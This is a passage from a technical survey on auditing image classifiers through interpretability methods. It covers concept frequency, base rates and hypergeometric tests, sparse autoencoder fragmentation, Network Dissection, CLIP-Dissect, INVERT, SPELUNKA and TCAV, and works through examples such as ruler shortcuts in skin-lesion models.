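Oikarinen and Weng's solution is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted to its activations on all images, not just the highest ones. For neuron 136, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. On new images, predictions from these sums had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. But the sums still leave a lot unexplained. In a test that replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones, the average score was 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect substitute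 and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's mean.

### Counting within activation ranges

An auditor can also repeat the simple count at several levels of activation. Oikarinen and Weng did this with class labels. They divided the range from zero to a neuron's maximum into eight bands of equal width and plotted each class's share of the images in every band. The dogs are easy to see in their chart of neuron 136. Equal widths leave few images in the top bands, so the shares there are noisy. Bands with equal numbers of images avoid this noise, but dividing 50,000 photographs into eight bands would put 6,250 in each, and a rare concept's share would be too small to notice.

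La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, used a clustering algorithm to divide the activations of each neuron in the last layer of a ResNet-18 into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of three labelled concepts that best matched where the neuron was active. In the lowest range, 93% of neurons got vague labels such as "black or blue or grey", and in the next, 37% did. Untrained networks got the same kind of label in every range, so activations with these labels probably don't represent anything specific. In the top three ranges, vague labels almost disappeared. One neuron's labels all referred to streets, in increasingly specific contexts as the activation rose.

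Skipping the lowest range would save a lot of labelling and is probably fine for a frequency count. However, a vague range can still affect the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes an experiment that masked one range of activations at a time, and concludes that networks use activations of every size.

The lowest activations can also be informative if the layer doesn't end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The ResNet-18 layer does end in one, so its lowest activations mean only that the neuron is off. La Rosa and colleagues also examined a DenseNet-161 layer without a ReLU. There, the middle range of activations, around zero, got vague labels for 95% of neurons, while the most negative and most positive ranges each got them for only 5%. An auditor should therefore count concepts at both ends of the range in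 such a layer.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

A unit is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) judged 31% of neurons in image classifiers to be polysemantic at their highest activations, while others represented a single coherent concept. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons over the full range of activations and judged about 85% to be polysemantic. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, and their criterion is strict: a neuron counted as not polysemantic only if its labels in all five activation ranges were related.

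Polysemantic units lower concept frequencies because several concepts share the top images. If a third of the top images show dogs, a third violins and a third oceans, no concept has a frequency much above a third, and the auditor may dismiss the unit as noise. The auditor can guard against this by sorting the top images into groups before counting. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) crops each image to the region where the neuron is most active, clusters the crops and names each cluster separately. For some neurons in that study, even the top images showed no consistent pattern.

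*DUNE*, a method by Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), splits the unit itself. It collects the unit's strongest activations and, for each one, calculates the contribution of every input from the previous layer by multiplying the input's value by its weight. It then groups activations with similar contributions and turns each group into a subunit with its own share of the weights.

Suppose a unit adds up 1.0 times a channel for tick marks, 0.8 times a channel for purple ink and 0.4 times a channel for brightness. DUNE might give the full tick-mark weight to a ruler subunit and the full ink weight to an ink subunit, and split the brightness weight equally between them. In a photograph where the three channels are 3, 0 and 1, the original unit's value is 3.4 and the subunits' values are 3.2 and 0.2. The subunits' values always add up to the original unit's value, so the model's output stays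 the same. The auditor can then count concepts for each subunit separately.

Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, replace the units with features that only approximate the layer. Bağcı and colleagues compared the two approaches on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels:

| Units | Similarity of top images | How well one concept predicts activation | Classification accuracy |
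|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Basic sparse autoencoder | 19.3 | 10.8 | 77.6% |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 82.2% |
| Matching-pursuit sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The basic autoencoder's top images were less alike than those of the original units, so the type of autoencoder matters. The similarity score uses the model's own representation of the images, which is a little circular. When three vision-language models judged the top images instead, DUNE came second out of twelve options, behind an older method that reconstructed the layer poorly.

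DUNE has its own weaknesses. It works on each unit separately, so several units can yield a subunit for the same concept. It also finds groups only among the activations it collects, so it would probably never find the dogs if it collected only the strongest activations of neuron 136.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the research company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most of this untangling is unnecessary. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts together. Cammarata helped find one of the best-known examples, a car feature in the 2010s network InceptionV1 that seemed to be spread over several dog neurons, but now thinks this was a misreading. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same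 data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, but these did not mix unrelated things.

The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on how far down the activation range one looks. It attributes much of the remaining polysemanticity to neurons that expand from one concept to related ones. Neuron 136 may be an example, since sled dogs connect snow and dogs, and "sled" is among the neuron's main concepts. Such a neuron is easier to understand than one that responds to an arbitrary mixture, but it causes the same problem for an auditor who counts only the top images.

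The DINOv2 results seem to contradict Cammarata, since splitting the units made their top images much more alike. However, those units are the outputs of a layer that combines 3,072 hidden neurons into 768 numbers, and the hidden neurons may well be cleaner. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) studied hidden neurons in vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. Neurons with a close counterpart in an independently trained model became more selective as models grew, while the rest remained less selective. The number of these shared neurons rose roughly with the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7, so a model with 15 times as many neurons has only about four to seven times as many shared ones.

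So Cammarata may be right about a growing number of neurons but not most of them, at least in the vision models Dravid and colleagues studied. Auditors can rarely choose how a model was built, but they can inspect a sample of its neurons at several activation levels, and split or replace the units only if the images are mixed.

### How good vision sparse autoencoder features are

Chiaburu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders in 27 set-ups, combining three types of autoencoder, three vision models and three image collections. The autoencoders reproduced 89% to 99% of the variation in the activations. To test whether the features made sense, the researchers divided images into a 4 by 4 grid and had a model caption each square. They gave a language model the captions and activations for five of a feature's top images and had it guess the concept, then predict the activations for five other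 top images and five random ones. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across set-ups.

Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that features are interpretable. The scores may be low partly because captions lose visual detail, but the test does measure something, because shuffling the captions in one set-up reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero. The score also correlated moderately with human judgement (0.62), though that check involved only 16 people, two features and 14 usable images. Another score, based on how similar a feature's top images are, was also low in every set-up. The two scores did not correlate, so an auditor who picks the "cleanest" features by one may get a different selection by the other.

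*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* identifies a more specific fault in these autoencoders, which process each image patch independently. Shuffling the patches would not change the training loss, so training does not favour one feature that covers a whole object over several that cover scattered pieces. The resulting activation maps have holes inside objects, and neighbouring patches of the same object activate different features. On DINOv2 activations, the researchers compared the best single feature for each type of object or region with a linear classifier on the same activations. With a TopK autoencoder, the feature's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 57.5% of the classifier's. Adding a training term that rewards agreement between neighbouring patches raised this to 65.4% but made reconstruction less accurate.

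Fragmentation is hard to notice in a frequency count. Suppose 500 of 10,000 photographs contain a ruler, and three features respond to separate groups of 200, 180 and 120 of them. Each feature also responds to 20 photographs without a ruler. Among the images that activate each feature, the concept frequency of rulers is 91%, 90% and 86%. All three look like excellent ruler detectors, though the best misses 300 of the 500 photographs with rulers. If the features instead respond to different parts of the same rulers, their top sets will overlap heavily, and the auditor may report one finding as three. In either case, switching off one feature would understate how much the model relies on rulers, because the other two would still be active.

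Holes in a feature's map lower its average activation but may leave the maximum unchanged, so average pooling can push photographs with rulers out of the top set. If the fragments also respond to other things, rulers may appear too rarely in each fragment's top set for the auditor to notice any of them. The auditor can check for fragmentation by taking all the photographs that contain a ruler and finding the share that activates each feature.

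## Concept frequency: definition, statistics and a worked example

Once an auditor has labelled the images and chosen a top set, concept frequency takes only a little counting. Let *n* be the number of images in the probe set and *K* the number of those that contain the concept. Let *k* be the number of highly activating images and *x* the number of those that contain the concept. The *concept frequency* *f* and the *base rate* *b* are

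$$f=\frac{x}{k},\qquad b=\frac{K}{n}.$$

Suppose a probe set has 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, and 500 of them show a ruler. Among the 100 photographs that most activate a unit, 20 show a ruler. The concept frequency is 20% and the base rate is 5%. The concept frequency means little without the base rate, because if 20% of all the photographs showed a ruler, 100 photographs picked at random would also include about 20 with a ruler.

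*Over-representation* is the difference, *f* − *b*, which is 15 percentage points here. The ratio *f*/*b* is 4. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) is the logarithm of that ratio:

$$\text{PMI}=\log_2\frac{P(\text{concept and top set})}{P(\text{concept})\,P(\text{top set})}=\log_2\frac{f}{b}.$$

In the example, 0.2% of all photographs both show a ruler and belong to the top set. If the two properties were unrelated, the expected share would be 5% × 1% = 0.05%. The observed share is four times that, so the PMI is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, one for each doubling. PMI is zero when there is no association and negative when the concept is rarer in the top set than elsewhere.

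The choice between these measures can reverse the order of an auditor's findings. Suppose the same top set also has more photographs with visible hair than expected, and two with a plaster, which only five photographs in the whole probe set show:

| Concept | Base rate | Concept frequency | Over-representation | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 1.3 | 0.4 bits |
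| Ruler | 5% | 20% | 15 points | 4 | 2 bits |
| Plaster | 0.05% | 2% | 1.95 points | 40 | 5.3 bits |

The difference tends to be larger for common concepts, and the ratio for rare ones. An auditor who ignores shifts below five points will miss the plaster, while one who sorts by PMI will rank it first based on only two photographs. The ratio also cannot exceed 1/*b*, so it is at most 2 for a concept that appears in half of all images. Reporting the four counts is safest, because readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

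### Could it be chance?

If the unit had nothing to do with rulers, its top set would resemble 100 photographs drawn at random without replacement. The number of rulers in such a draw follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X=x)=\frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{n-K}{k-x}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Its mean is *kb* = 5, and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{k\,b\,(1-b)\,\frac{n-k}{n-1}}\approx 2.2.$$

Twenty rulers is therefore almost seven standard deviations above what chance predicts. The probability of getting 20 or more by chance is about 1 in 12 million. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation would give a probability tens of thousands of times too small, so the exact formula is worth using. Ten rulers would have been enough for the usual 5% threshold for a single test, but an auditor who tests thousands of concepts needs a much stricter one.

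The formula treats the photographs as independent, which is often wrong. Suppose the 10,000 photographs show 2,500 lesions, each photographed four times, and the four photographs of a lesion always enter the top set together. The top set then contains 25 lesions, 5 of them with rulers, and the probability rises from 1 in 12 million to about 0.7%. An auditor should remove near-duplicates first or count patients instead of photographs.

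A *bootstrap* gives a range for the size of the over-representation, which the test does not. The auditor draws 10,000 photographs from the probe set with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, then picks the top 100 again and recalculates the over-representation. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the range. For the ruler, it would run from about 7 to 23 percentage points. The standard deviation of these results is about 4 points, compared with 2.2 under chance, because a count out of 100 varies more when the underlying share is 20% than when it is 5%.

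This interval reflects only the random variation from sampling images for the probe set. It doesn't account for labelling errors or the effect of choosing a different image collection.

### How the size of the top set changes the result

Suppose the auditor counts rulers at several depths of the same ranking:

| Size of top set | Photographs with a ruler | Concept frequency | Ratio | PMI | Probability by chance |
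|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 8 | 3 bits | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 4 | 2 bits | 1 in 12 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 2 | 1 bit | 1 in 240 billion |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 1 | 0 bits | – |

Rulers are most concentrated in the top 10 photographs, but the statistical evidence is strongest for the top 1,000, where the association is weaker. A tiny probability shows that an association exists, but it is a poor measure of how strong the association is. With only 10 photographs, the over-representation is 35 percentage points, give or take about 30, so the 40% could easily be due to chance in a few images.

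An auditor who tries many sizes for the top set and reports the most striking one will exaggerate the result. It is better to fix one size in advance and show the others beside it. In this example, rulers become steadily less common further down the ranking, as expected if they raise the unit's activation. If a concept became more common further down, as dogs do below the snow scenes in neuron 136, the top set would be a poor summary of the unit.

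### High frequency, low coverage

*Coverage* is the share of all images with the concept that are in the top set, *x*/*K*. For the ruler unit, it is 20/500, or 4%.

A unit can have a very high concept frequency and still miss most images that contain the concept. Suppose 95 of the top 100 photographs show a ruler. The ratio is 19, but 405 of the 500 photographs with rulers, or 81%, are outside the top set. This is partly because a set of 100 can't include more than a fifth of the 500, so the auditor has to look at the unit's activations on the other 405. If these are clearly higher than on photographs without rulers, the top set was just too small. If they are no higher, the unit responds only to some rulers, as a fragmented sparse autoencoder feature does.

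*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on images of two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Both "pet" and "animal" have a concept frequency of 100% among its active images, even though the neuron is inactive on half of the animals. Concept frequency alone therefore can't distinguish the correct concept from one that is too broad.

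They turned this into a test for measures of how well a concept fits a neuron. They took the concept that best described a neuron and added its label to random images until the label was about twice as common. A good measure should score the spoiled labels lower. Concept frequency did so for 0% of neurons, because extra labels cannot lower the count in the top set.

Dividing the concept frequency by the base rate is better than subtracting the base rate for detecting names that are too broad. If someone doubled the ruler labels in this way, the concept frequency would rise to about 24% and the base rate to 10%. The over-representation would fall only from 15 points to 14, while the ratio would fall from 4 to 2.4.

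The opposite problem is a unit that covers nearly all images of a concept because it is active on nearly everything. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, examined the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier. Neuron 43 was active on 95.5% of images of a central reservation (the strip between the two sides of a motorway), but also on 85.0% of images without one. Let *c* be the share of images with the concept that activate the unit, and *s* the share of images without it that do. The concept frequency among all the activating images is

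$$f=\frac{c\,b}{c\,b+s\,(1-b)}.$$

If central reservations appeared in 5% of images, they would appear in only 5.6% of the images that activate neuron 43. Raising the threshold to 60% of the neuron's maximum activation reduces *s* to 2.9% and presumably also lowers coverage.

Dalal and colleagues treat *s* as the probability that a detection is wrong, but that probability can be much higher than *s* when the concept is rare. For their "buffet" neuron, *s* is 12.4% at a fifth of the maximum activation, and *c* is at most 83.6%. If 5% of images contained buffets, at least 74% of the detections would be wrong.

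Such mistakes are easy to make because papers use the terms differently. Oikarinen and colleagues call concept frequency "recall" and coverage "precision", since they treat the concept as a prediction of whether the neuron is active. The same three researchers swap the two words in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025). *Beyond Interpretability* uses "concept coverage" for concept frequency. In *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), the coverage score is the share of all images that the concept correctly classifies as activating or not. The ruler would score 94.4% on that measure, and a concept that appeared in no photograph would score 99%. Comparing numbers from different papers therefore requires checking their formulas first.

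Coverage is also harder to estimate for rare concepts. Yan and colleagues simulated a concept that appeared in 0.1% of images and a neuron that was active on 5%. With a probe set of 10,000 images, an auditor could estimate frequency from about 500 active images, but coverage from only about 10 images with the concept, so the simulated errors were much larger for coverage.

### Network Dissection: overlap with outlines

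Network Dissection measures frequency and coverage together, and does so pixel by pixel. With *M*(*x*) as the region where a channel's activation exceeds its threshold and *L*(*x*) as the region that annotators outlined for the concept, the overlap score is called the intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\sum_x |M(x)\cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x)\cup L(x)|}.$$

The same formula works for whole images. In the ruler example, 20 photographs are in both sets and 580 are in at least one, so the IoU is 3.4%. It relates to the two simpler measures by

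$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}}=\frac{1}{\text{frequency}}+\frac{1}{\text{coverage}}-1,$$

so it can be high only if both are. That is why it passed the doubled-labels test, along with a companion test that deleted half of the labels.

Outlines also help when a unit responds to large lesions that happen to have rulers beside them, because the unit's active region barely overlaps the ruler's outline.

*Network Dissection* also tested whether it makes sense to name single channels. The researchers mixed the 256 channels of one layer by a random rotation, which preserves all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts that matched a channel fell by 80%. This suggests that the original channels match concepts better than random directions do.

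Raters accepted the method's names more often in later layers. For channels that people could interpret, they accepted 71% of the method's names in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer they accepted only 37% of the method's names, partly because the dataset had few labels for simple colours and textures.

### CLIP-Dissect: soft mutual information

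Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, replaced the human labels with a CLIP-type model. For each probe image *x*, the model compares the image with every phrase on a list and converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to one. Call the result for phrase *t* *p*(*t*|*x*). The method then gives each phrase the score

$$\text{SoftWPMI}(t)=\sum_x \ln\!\big[1+w(x)\,(p(t|x)-1)\big]-\lambda\ln p(t).$$

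The weight *w*(*x*) is the assumed probability that the image belongs to the unit's true set of examples. It falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. The last term lowers the score of phrases that fit the top images of many units in the layer, and *λ* controls how strongly it does so.

The soft weights limit how much a single odd image can lower the score. Suppose the CLIP-type model gives "ruler" a probability of 0.001 for the hundredth image. That image would contribute ln 0.001 = −6.9 to the score with full membership (*w* = 1), but only −3.5 with a weight of 0.97. A few images without a ruler therefore don't eliminate the name.

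This score differs from the PMI of the worked example in two ways that matter for an audit. First, a phrase's score depends on the other phrases in the list, so adding "tape measure" may lower the score for "ruler" even though the photographs are the same. Second, the score is relative to other units in the layer rather than to the whole probe set. If half the units had rulers in their top images, the score for "ruler" would drop for all of them, and the auditor could overlook a shortcut because it was so common in the layer.

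The method can identify a concept that is missing from the probe set. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct name for each neuron is its class. With a probe set that contained no dogs, the method still chose the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons, whereas a count would have been zero for every breed. This is useful for naming neurons, but it shows that the score is partly the CLIP-type model's prediction of what would activate the unit. *CoSy* raises a related objection, that the descriptions come from a model that is itself hard to interpret.

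### INVERT: ranking accuracy

INVERT, introduced by Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, has no top set. It scores a concept by the AUROC (AUC for short) of the unit's activations *a*, taken over all pairs of one image with the concept and one without it:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } a(\text{without})<a(\text{with})}{K\,(n-K)}.$$

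A score of 0.5 means the activations carry no information about the concept, and 1 means perfect separation. The Mann–Whitney test, which is based on the same pairs, gives the probability of getting such a result by chance.

AUC and concept frequency can give very different results. If 50 of 10,000 photographs show purple ink and they take places 401 to 450 in a unit's ranking, the AUC is 0.96, but the concept frequency in the top 100 is zero. The unit with 95 photographs of rulers in its top 100 has an AUC of only about 0.6 if its activations on the other 405 photographs with rulers are no higher than on photographs without them. An auditor relying on AUC would miss a shortcut that affects the most extreme cases.

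AUC also favours narrow concepts. When Oikarinen and colleagues deleted half of a concept's labels, INVERT's version of AUC fell for only 53% of neurons. If 250 of the 500 ruler images lose their labels, they make up just 2.6% of the images now labelled as having no ruler, so the 250 that keep their labels still outrank nearly all the others.

Bykov and colleagues had noticed the same tendency and let the user set a minimum base rate. They also combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not". For one neuron in a ResNet-18, the best combination of three labels was "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96 and a base rate of 0.3%. When they required a base rate of at least 1%, the best combination was a broader one about public transport and motor vehicles, with an AUC of 0.82.

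Their audit of another neuron shows how much a neuron's name depends on the available labels. INVERT first named neuron 154 "African chameleon". After the researchers added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the name changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. This was useful to discover because the neuron also had one of the three largest weights for the class "carton". But the researchers already knew that such models respond to Chinese watermarks, and without that knowledge the neuron would have kept its original name.

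INVERT chose the right class for 73% to 87% of output neurons in three ImageNet classifiers, compared with about 19% for Network Dissection. Network Dissection was at a disadvantage because it had to use rough boxes instead of outlines. CLIP-Dissect reached 95% in its own test on a different network. Hidden neurons rarely match one class as closely as output neurons do, so these figures probably overstate how accurately all three methods label hidden neurons.

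To test how stable neuron names are, Yan and colleagues resampled the probe set 100 times and renamed the neurons in a ResNet-50 each time. Network Dissection's names changed less than CLIP-Dissect's, which were more varied and sometimes as abstract as "fostering". The researchers suggest that the outlines Network Dissection uses help keep its names stable. An auditor can use the same resampling to report every name that comes up often instead of only one.

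### SPELUNKA: frequency without labels

SPELUNKA, which Parent and colleagues published in October 2026, turns over-representation into an automated audit. The audited models are CLIP-type models, and the unit is the score that a model gives each image for a text query, such as "person". The labels come from captions written by BLIP, from which Llama 3.1 extracts objects and descriptors ("entities"). Three steps follow:

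1. A clustering algorithm merges entities with the same meaning, such as "tv" and "television". Entities must appear at least 10 times in the dataset.
2. The audited model ranks the images by their score for the query, and the auditor calculates each entity's over-representation in the top *k*.
3. The auditor repeats the calculation on 1,000 bootstrap samples, and keeps entities whose 95% interval excludes zero. The main charts also require a shift of at least five points.

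For the query "person" on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, 20 entities met these conditions in at least one of the five models. The largest shifts in AIMv2, a 2024 model, were 18.7 points for "Asian woman", 16.9 for "Asian man" and 12.3 for "smiling". Parent and colleagues do not give *k* for these results, so it is unclear how far down the ranking the shifts extend.

The query "good" has no right answer for a photograph of a face, so measuring accuracy could not have revealed a problem. AIMv2 ranked smiling faces disproportionately high. When the researchers removed the direction for the unwanted concept from the query's vector, the share of smiling faces fell to about the base rate. This result is stronger evidence than the count, because people who smile in photographs may differ in other ways that affect the score.

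Parent and colleagues repeated the "person" query on UTKFace, another collection of faces, to find out whether the associations came from the models or from FairFace. Of the 15 associations they could compare, 14 had the same sign on both datasets. The exception was "smiling" in one CLIP model, which went from −8.7 points to +2.0. Each association pairs one entity with one model, and seven of the 15 come from AIMv2, so they are not 15 independent confirmations. The sizes were less consistent than the signs. "Shirt" fell from 6.1 points to 0.4 in another CLIP model, and only eight of the 15 would have passed the five-point minimum on UTKFace. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers select results for being large.

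This is decent evidence that the larger associations are not quirks of one dataset. It is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because the pipeline could tend to mislabel the same kinds of face in both collections.

The paper's average AUROC of 0.93 comes from a different test. For each of six queries, the researchers took the 16 entities with the largest shifts and used a CLIP model to score every image against each entity. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then used these 16 scores to predict whether an image was in the top 5% for the query. The AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

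The same CLIP model supplied both the 16 scores and the ranking, so the test shows that the entities' scores carry a lot of information about the ranking. The figure is not the share of SPELUNKA's findings that are correct, because the test does not check whether the images contain the entities or whether the entities cause the high scores. The rival methods did not include 16 random phrases, which would have been a useful control because Tapli and colleagues could classify ImageNet photographs using scores for random letter strings. SPELUNKA's lead on jewellery also depended on using many entities. With eight entities, its AUROC was 0.75, slightly below the best rival's 0.78, and with 16 it was 0.93 against 0.80.

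A smaller experiment tests the count more directly. The researchers converted half of a set of television photographs to greyscale and queried a CLIP model for "expensive". None of the top 20 images were greyscale, compared with the ten expected by chance. The probability of getting none by chance is less than one in a million. SPELUNKA ranked "black-and-white" as the most biased entity. This result shows that the pipeline can find a large shift in a property that captions mention, but a five-point shift in something captions often omit would be much harder to find.

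## Concept sensitivity measured along a direction inside the model

Measures of concept sensitivity are meant to show what a model would do without a concept, such as rulers. Finding many rulers among a unit's top images doesn't show this. In the most widely used version, an auditor finds a direction in a layer's activations that represents the concept, then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the class score. Kim and colleagues introduced this method as TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors").

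### TCAV step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether rulers raise a classifier's melanoma score.

1. The auditor chooses a layer, collects photographs with rulers and a set of random photographs, and records the layer's activations for both sets. Thirty examples of a concept were enough in some of Kim and colleagues' tests. In a convolutional layer, each channel at each position counts as a separate activation.
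2. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart. Its weights, one per activation, form a vector perpendicular to the boundary between the sets. Scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the ruler side, this vector *v* is the *concept direction*, or concept activation vector (CAV).
3. For each photograph of a melanoma, the auditor computes the gradient of the melanoma score, which lists how fast the score rises with each activation. Multiplying the gradient by *v*, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the slope of the score along the concept direction.
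4. The *TCAV score* is the share of melanoma photographs for which this slope is positive.
5. The auditor repeats all this with fresh random photographs, typically 500 times, and uses a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5.

The slope in step 3 is a directional derivative. If *f*(*x*) stands for the layer's activations on photograph *x*, and *h* for the rest of the network, which turns them into the melanoma score, it is

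$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h(f(x)+\epsilon v)-h(f(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v.$$

A TCAV score of 1 means that a tiny step towards "ruler" would raise the melanoma score of every photograph, and a score near 0.5 usually means no consistent effect. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a score of 0 is ambiguous, because the derivative could be negative on every photograph or exactly zero. The derivative also describes only an infinitely small step. Adding a ruler is a much larger change, so RCAV and similar methods take finite steps.

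### A small turn can reverse the score

Measured concept sensitivity depends heavily on finding the right direction, as an example layer with two activations shows. Suppose the gradient of the melanoma score is (2, −1) for every photograph, so the score rises by 2 for each unit of the first activation and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. A constant gradient like this is common in a network's last layer, where the class score is often a weighted sum of the activations.

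With one batch of random photographs, the classifier finds the direction (0.6, 0.8). With another batch, it finds (0.4, 0.917). The slopes are

$$2(0.6)-1(0.8)=0.4,\qquad 2(0.4)-1(0.917)\approx-0.12.$$

Every photograph has a positive slope along the first direction and a negative slope along the second, so the TCAV scores are 1 and 0 respectively. The two directions are only about 13 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.97.

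The score flips so easily because both directions are nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Their slopes, 0.4 and −0.12, are small compared with the steepest possible slope in this layer, 2.24, but the TCAV score depends only on their signs. Real layers have thousands of activations, so unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Slopes near zero are therefore probably common for concepts that have little effect on the model's output.

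### The first experiments

Kim and colleagues first tried TCAV on two well-known image classifiers. Many results matched common sense. For example, "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. Some results pointed to biases, such as a strong link between the concept "female" and the class "apron".

To test TCAV where the answer was known, Kim and colleagues returned to their captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They had trained each of the four networks with a different share of the correct captions replaced by random words. High accuracy on photographs without captions indicated that a network used the picture. For cabs, both this accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture were high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. The researchers concluded that TCAV closely tracked what the networks used.

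TCAV did less well in a similar experiment, reported in *Visual-TCAV* by De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024). They trained five small networks on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with coloured letter tags pasted into anywhere from none to all of a network's training photographs. They then tested the networks on photographs with the wrong tags. The more tagged photographs a network had trained on, the more mistakes it made, especially on cucumbers with a taxi's tag. TCAV gave sensible scores for the network trained without tags. For the other networks, it gave high scores to both objects and tags, even though the accuracy figures showed that their importance differed greatly.

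So TCAV may well detect that a network associates a tag with a class without showing whether the tag matters more than the object. De Santis and colleagues' alternative adds up gradients as the activations grow from zero to their actual values, which preserves the size of each contribution. Its scores followed the accuracy figures more closely than TCAV's did. It also gave almost no importance to the zebra tag in the network trained entirely on tagged photographs, which did ignore that tag and classified anything without one of the other two tags as a zebra.

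Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade. This could explain why the model often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight. But Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation by editing aneurysms in or out of the images, so the only evidence for it is that it is plausible and fits the TCAV scores.

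### What the significance test can establish

The t-test over repeated runs filters out some meaningless results. In one layer of a classifier, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras, but the score was unstable across runs, so Kim and colleagues discarded it. A stable score can still reflect a tiny effect. A concept whose slope is 0.001 on every photograph in every run passes the test as easily as one whose slope is 10.

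The test also becomes easier to pass as the auditor adds runs. Suppose the TCAV score averages 0.52 over the runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 30 runs, the t-statistic is 0.02 / (0.1/√30) = 1.1, which is not statistically significant. After 500 runs with the same model and the same average score, it is 4.5, and the probability of such a result by chance is about 1 in 100,000.

Only the random photographs change between runs, so if most of the ruler photographs come from one clinic with yellowish lighting, all 500 directions may partly represent yellow light. The score could then be stable enough to pass the test even though it partly measures sensitivity to yellow light rather than rulers.

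Comparing a concept's scores with 0.5 is questionable, because the scores of directions trained to separate two random sets of images don't necessarily average 0.5. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) instead compare a concept's scores with the scores of these random directions.

Schnoor and colleagues identify another problem, which affects concepts that make little difference to the output. They model the measured slope for one photograph as the true slope *μ* plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation *σ*/√*N*, where *N* is the number of example images. The probability of a positive sign is then

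$$P(S>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If *μ* is zero, this probability is 0.5 for any *N*. More examples bring the measured slope closer to zero, but it remains equally likely to fall on either side, so the sign is always a coin flip.

They recommend replacing each yes-or-no sign with Φ(*S*/*τ*), where *τ* is the standard error of the slope for that photograph. If *τ* is 0.4 in the two-activation example, the slopes of 0.4 and −0.12 become 0.84 and 0.38 instead of 1 and 0. Under their assumptions, each value is the probability that the true slope is positive.

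They also advise using all the examples to estimate one direction, instead of the usual practice of splitting them into batches and averaging the scores. Suppose √*N* *μ*/*σ* is 2 with all the examples, which gives a 98% chance of the correct sign. In each of four equal batches it is 1, so the average score would be around 0.84. Splitting therefore pulls scores towards 0.5. The new score fixes the coin-flip problem, but it still doesn't measure the size of the effect. With enough examples, *τ* becomes so small that even a negligible positive slope scores close to 1.

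### Directions that pick up the background

These statistical repairs assume that the direction represents the right concept, but it may not. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to a direction for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, apparently because the direction represented suits.

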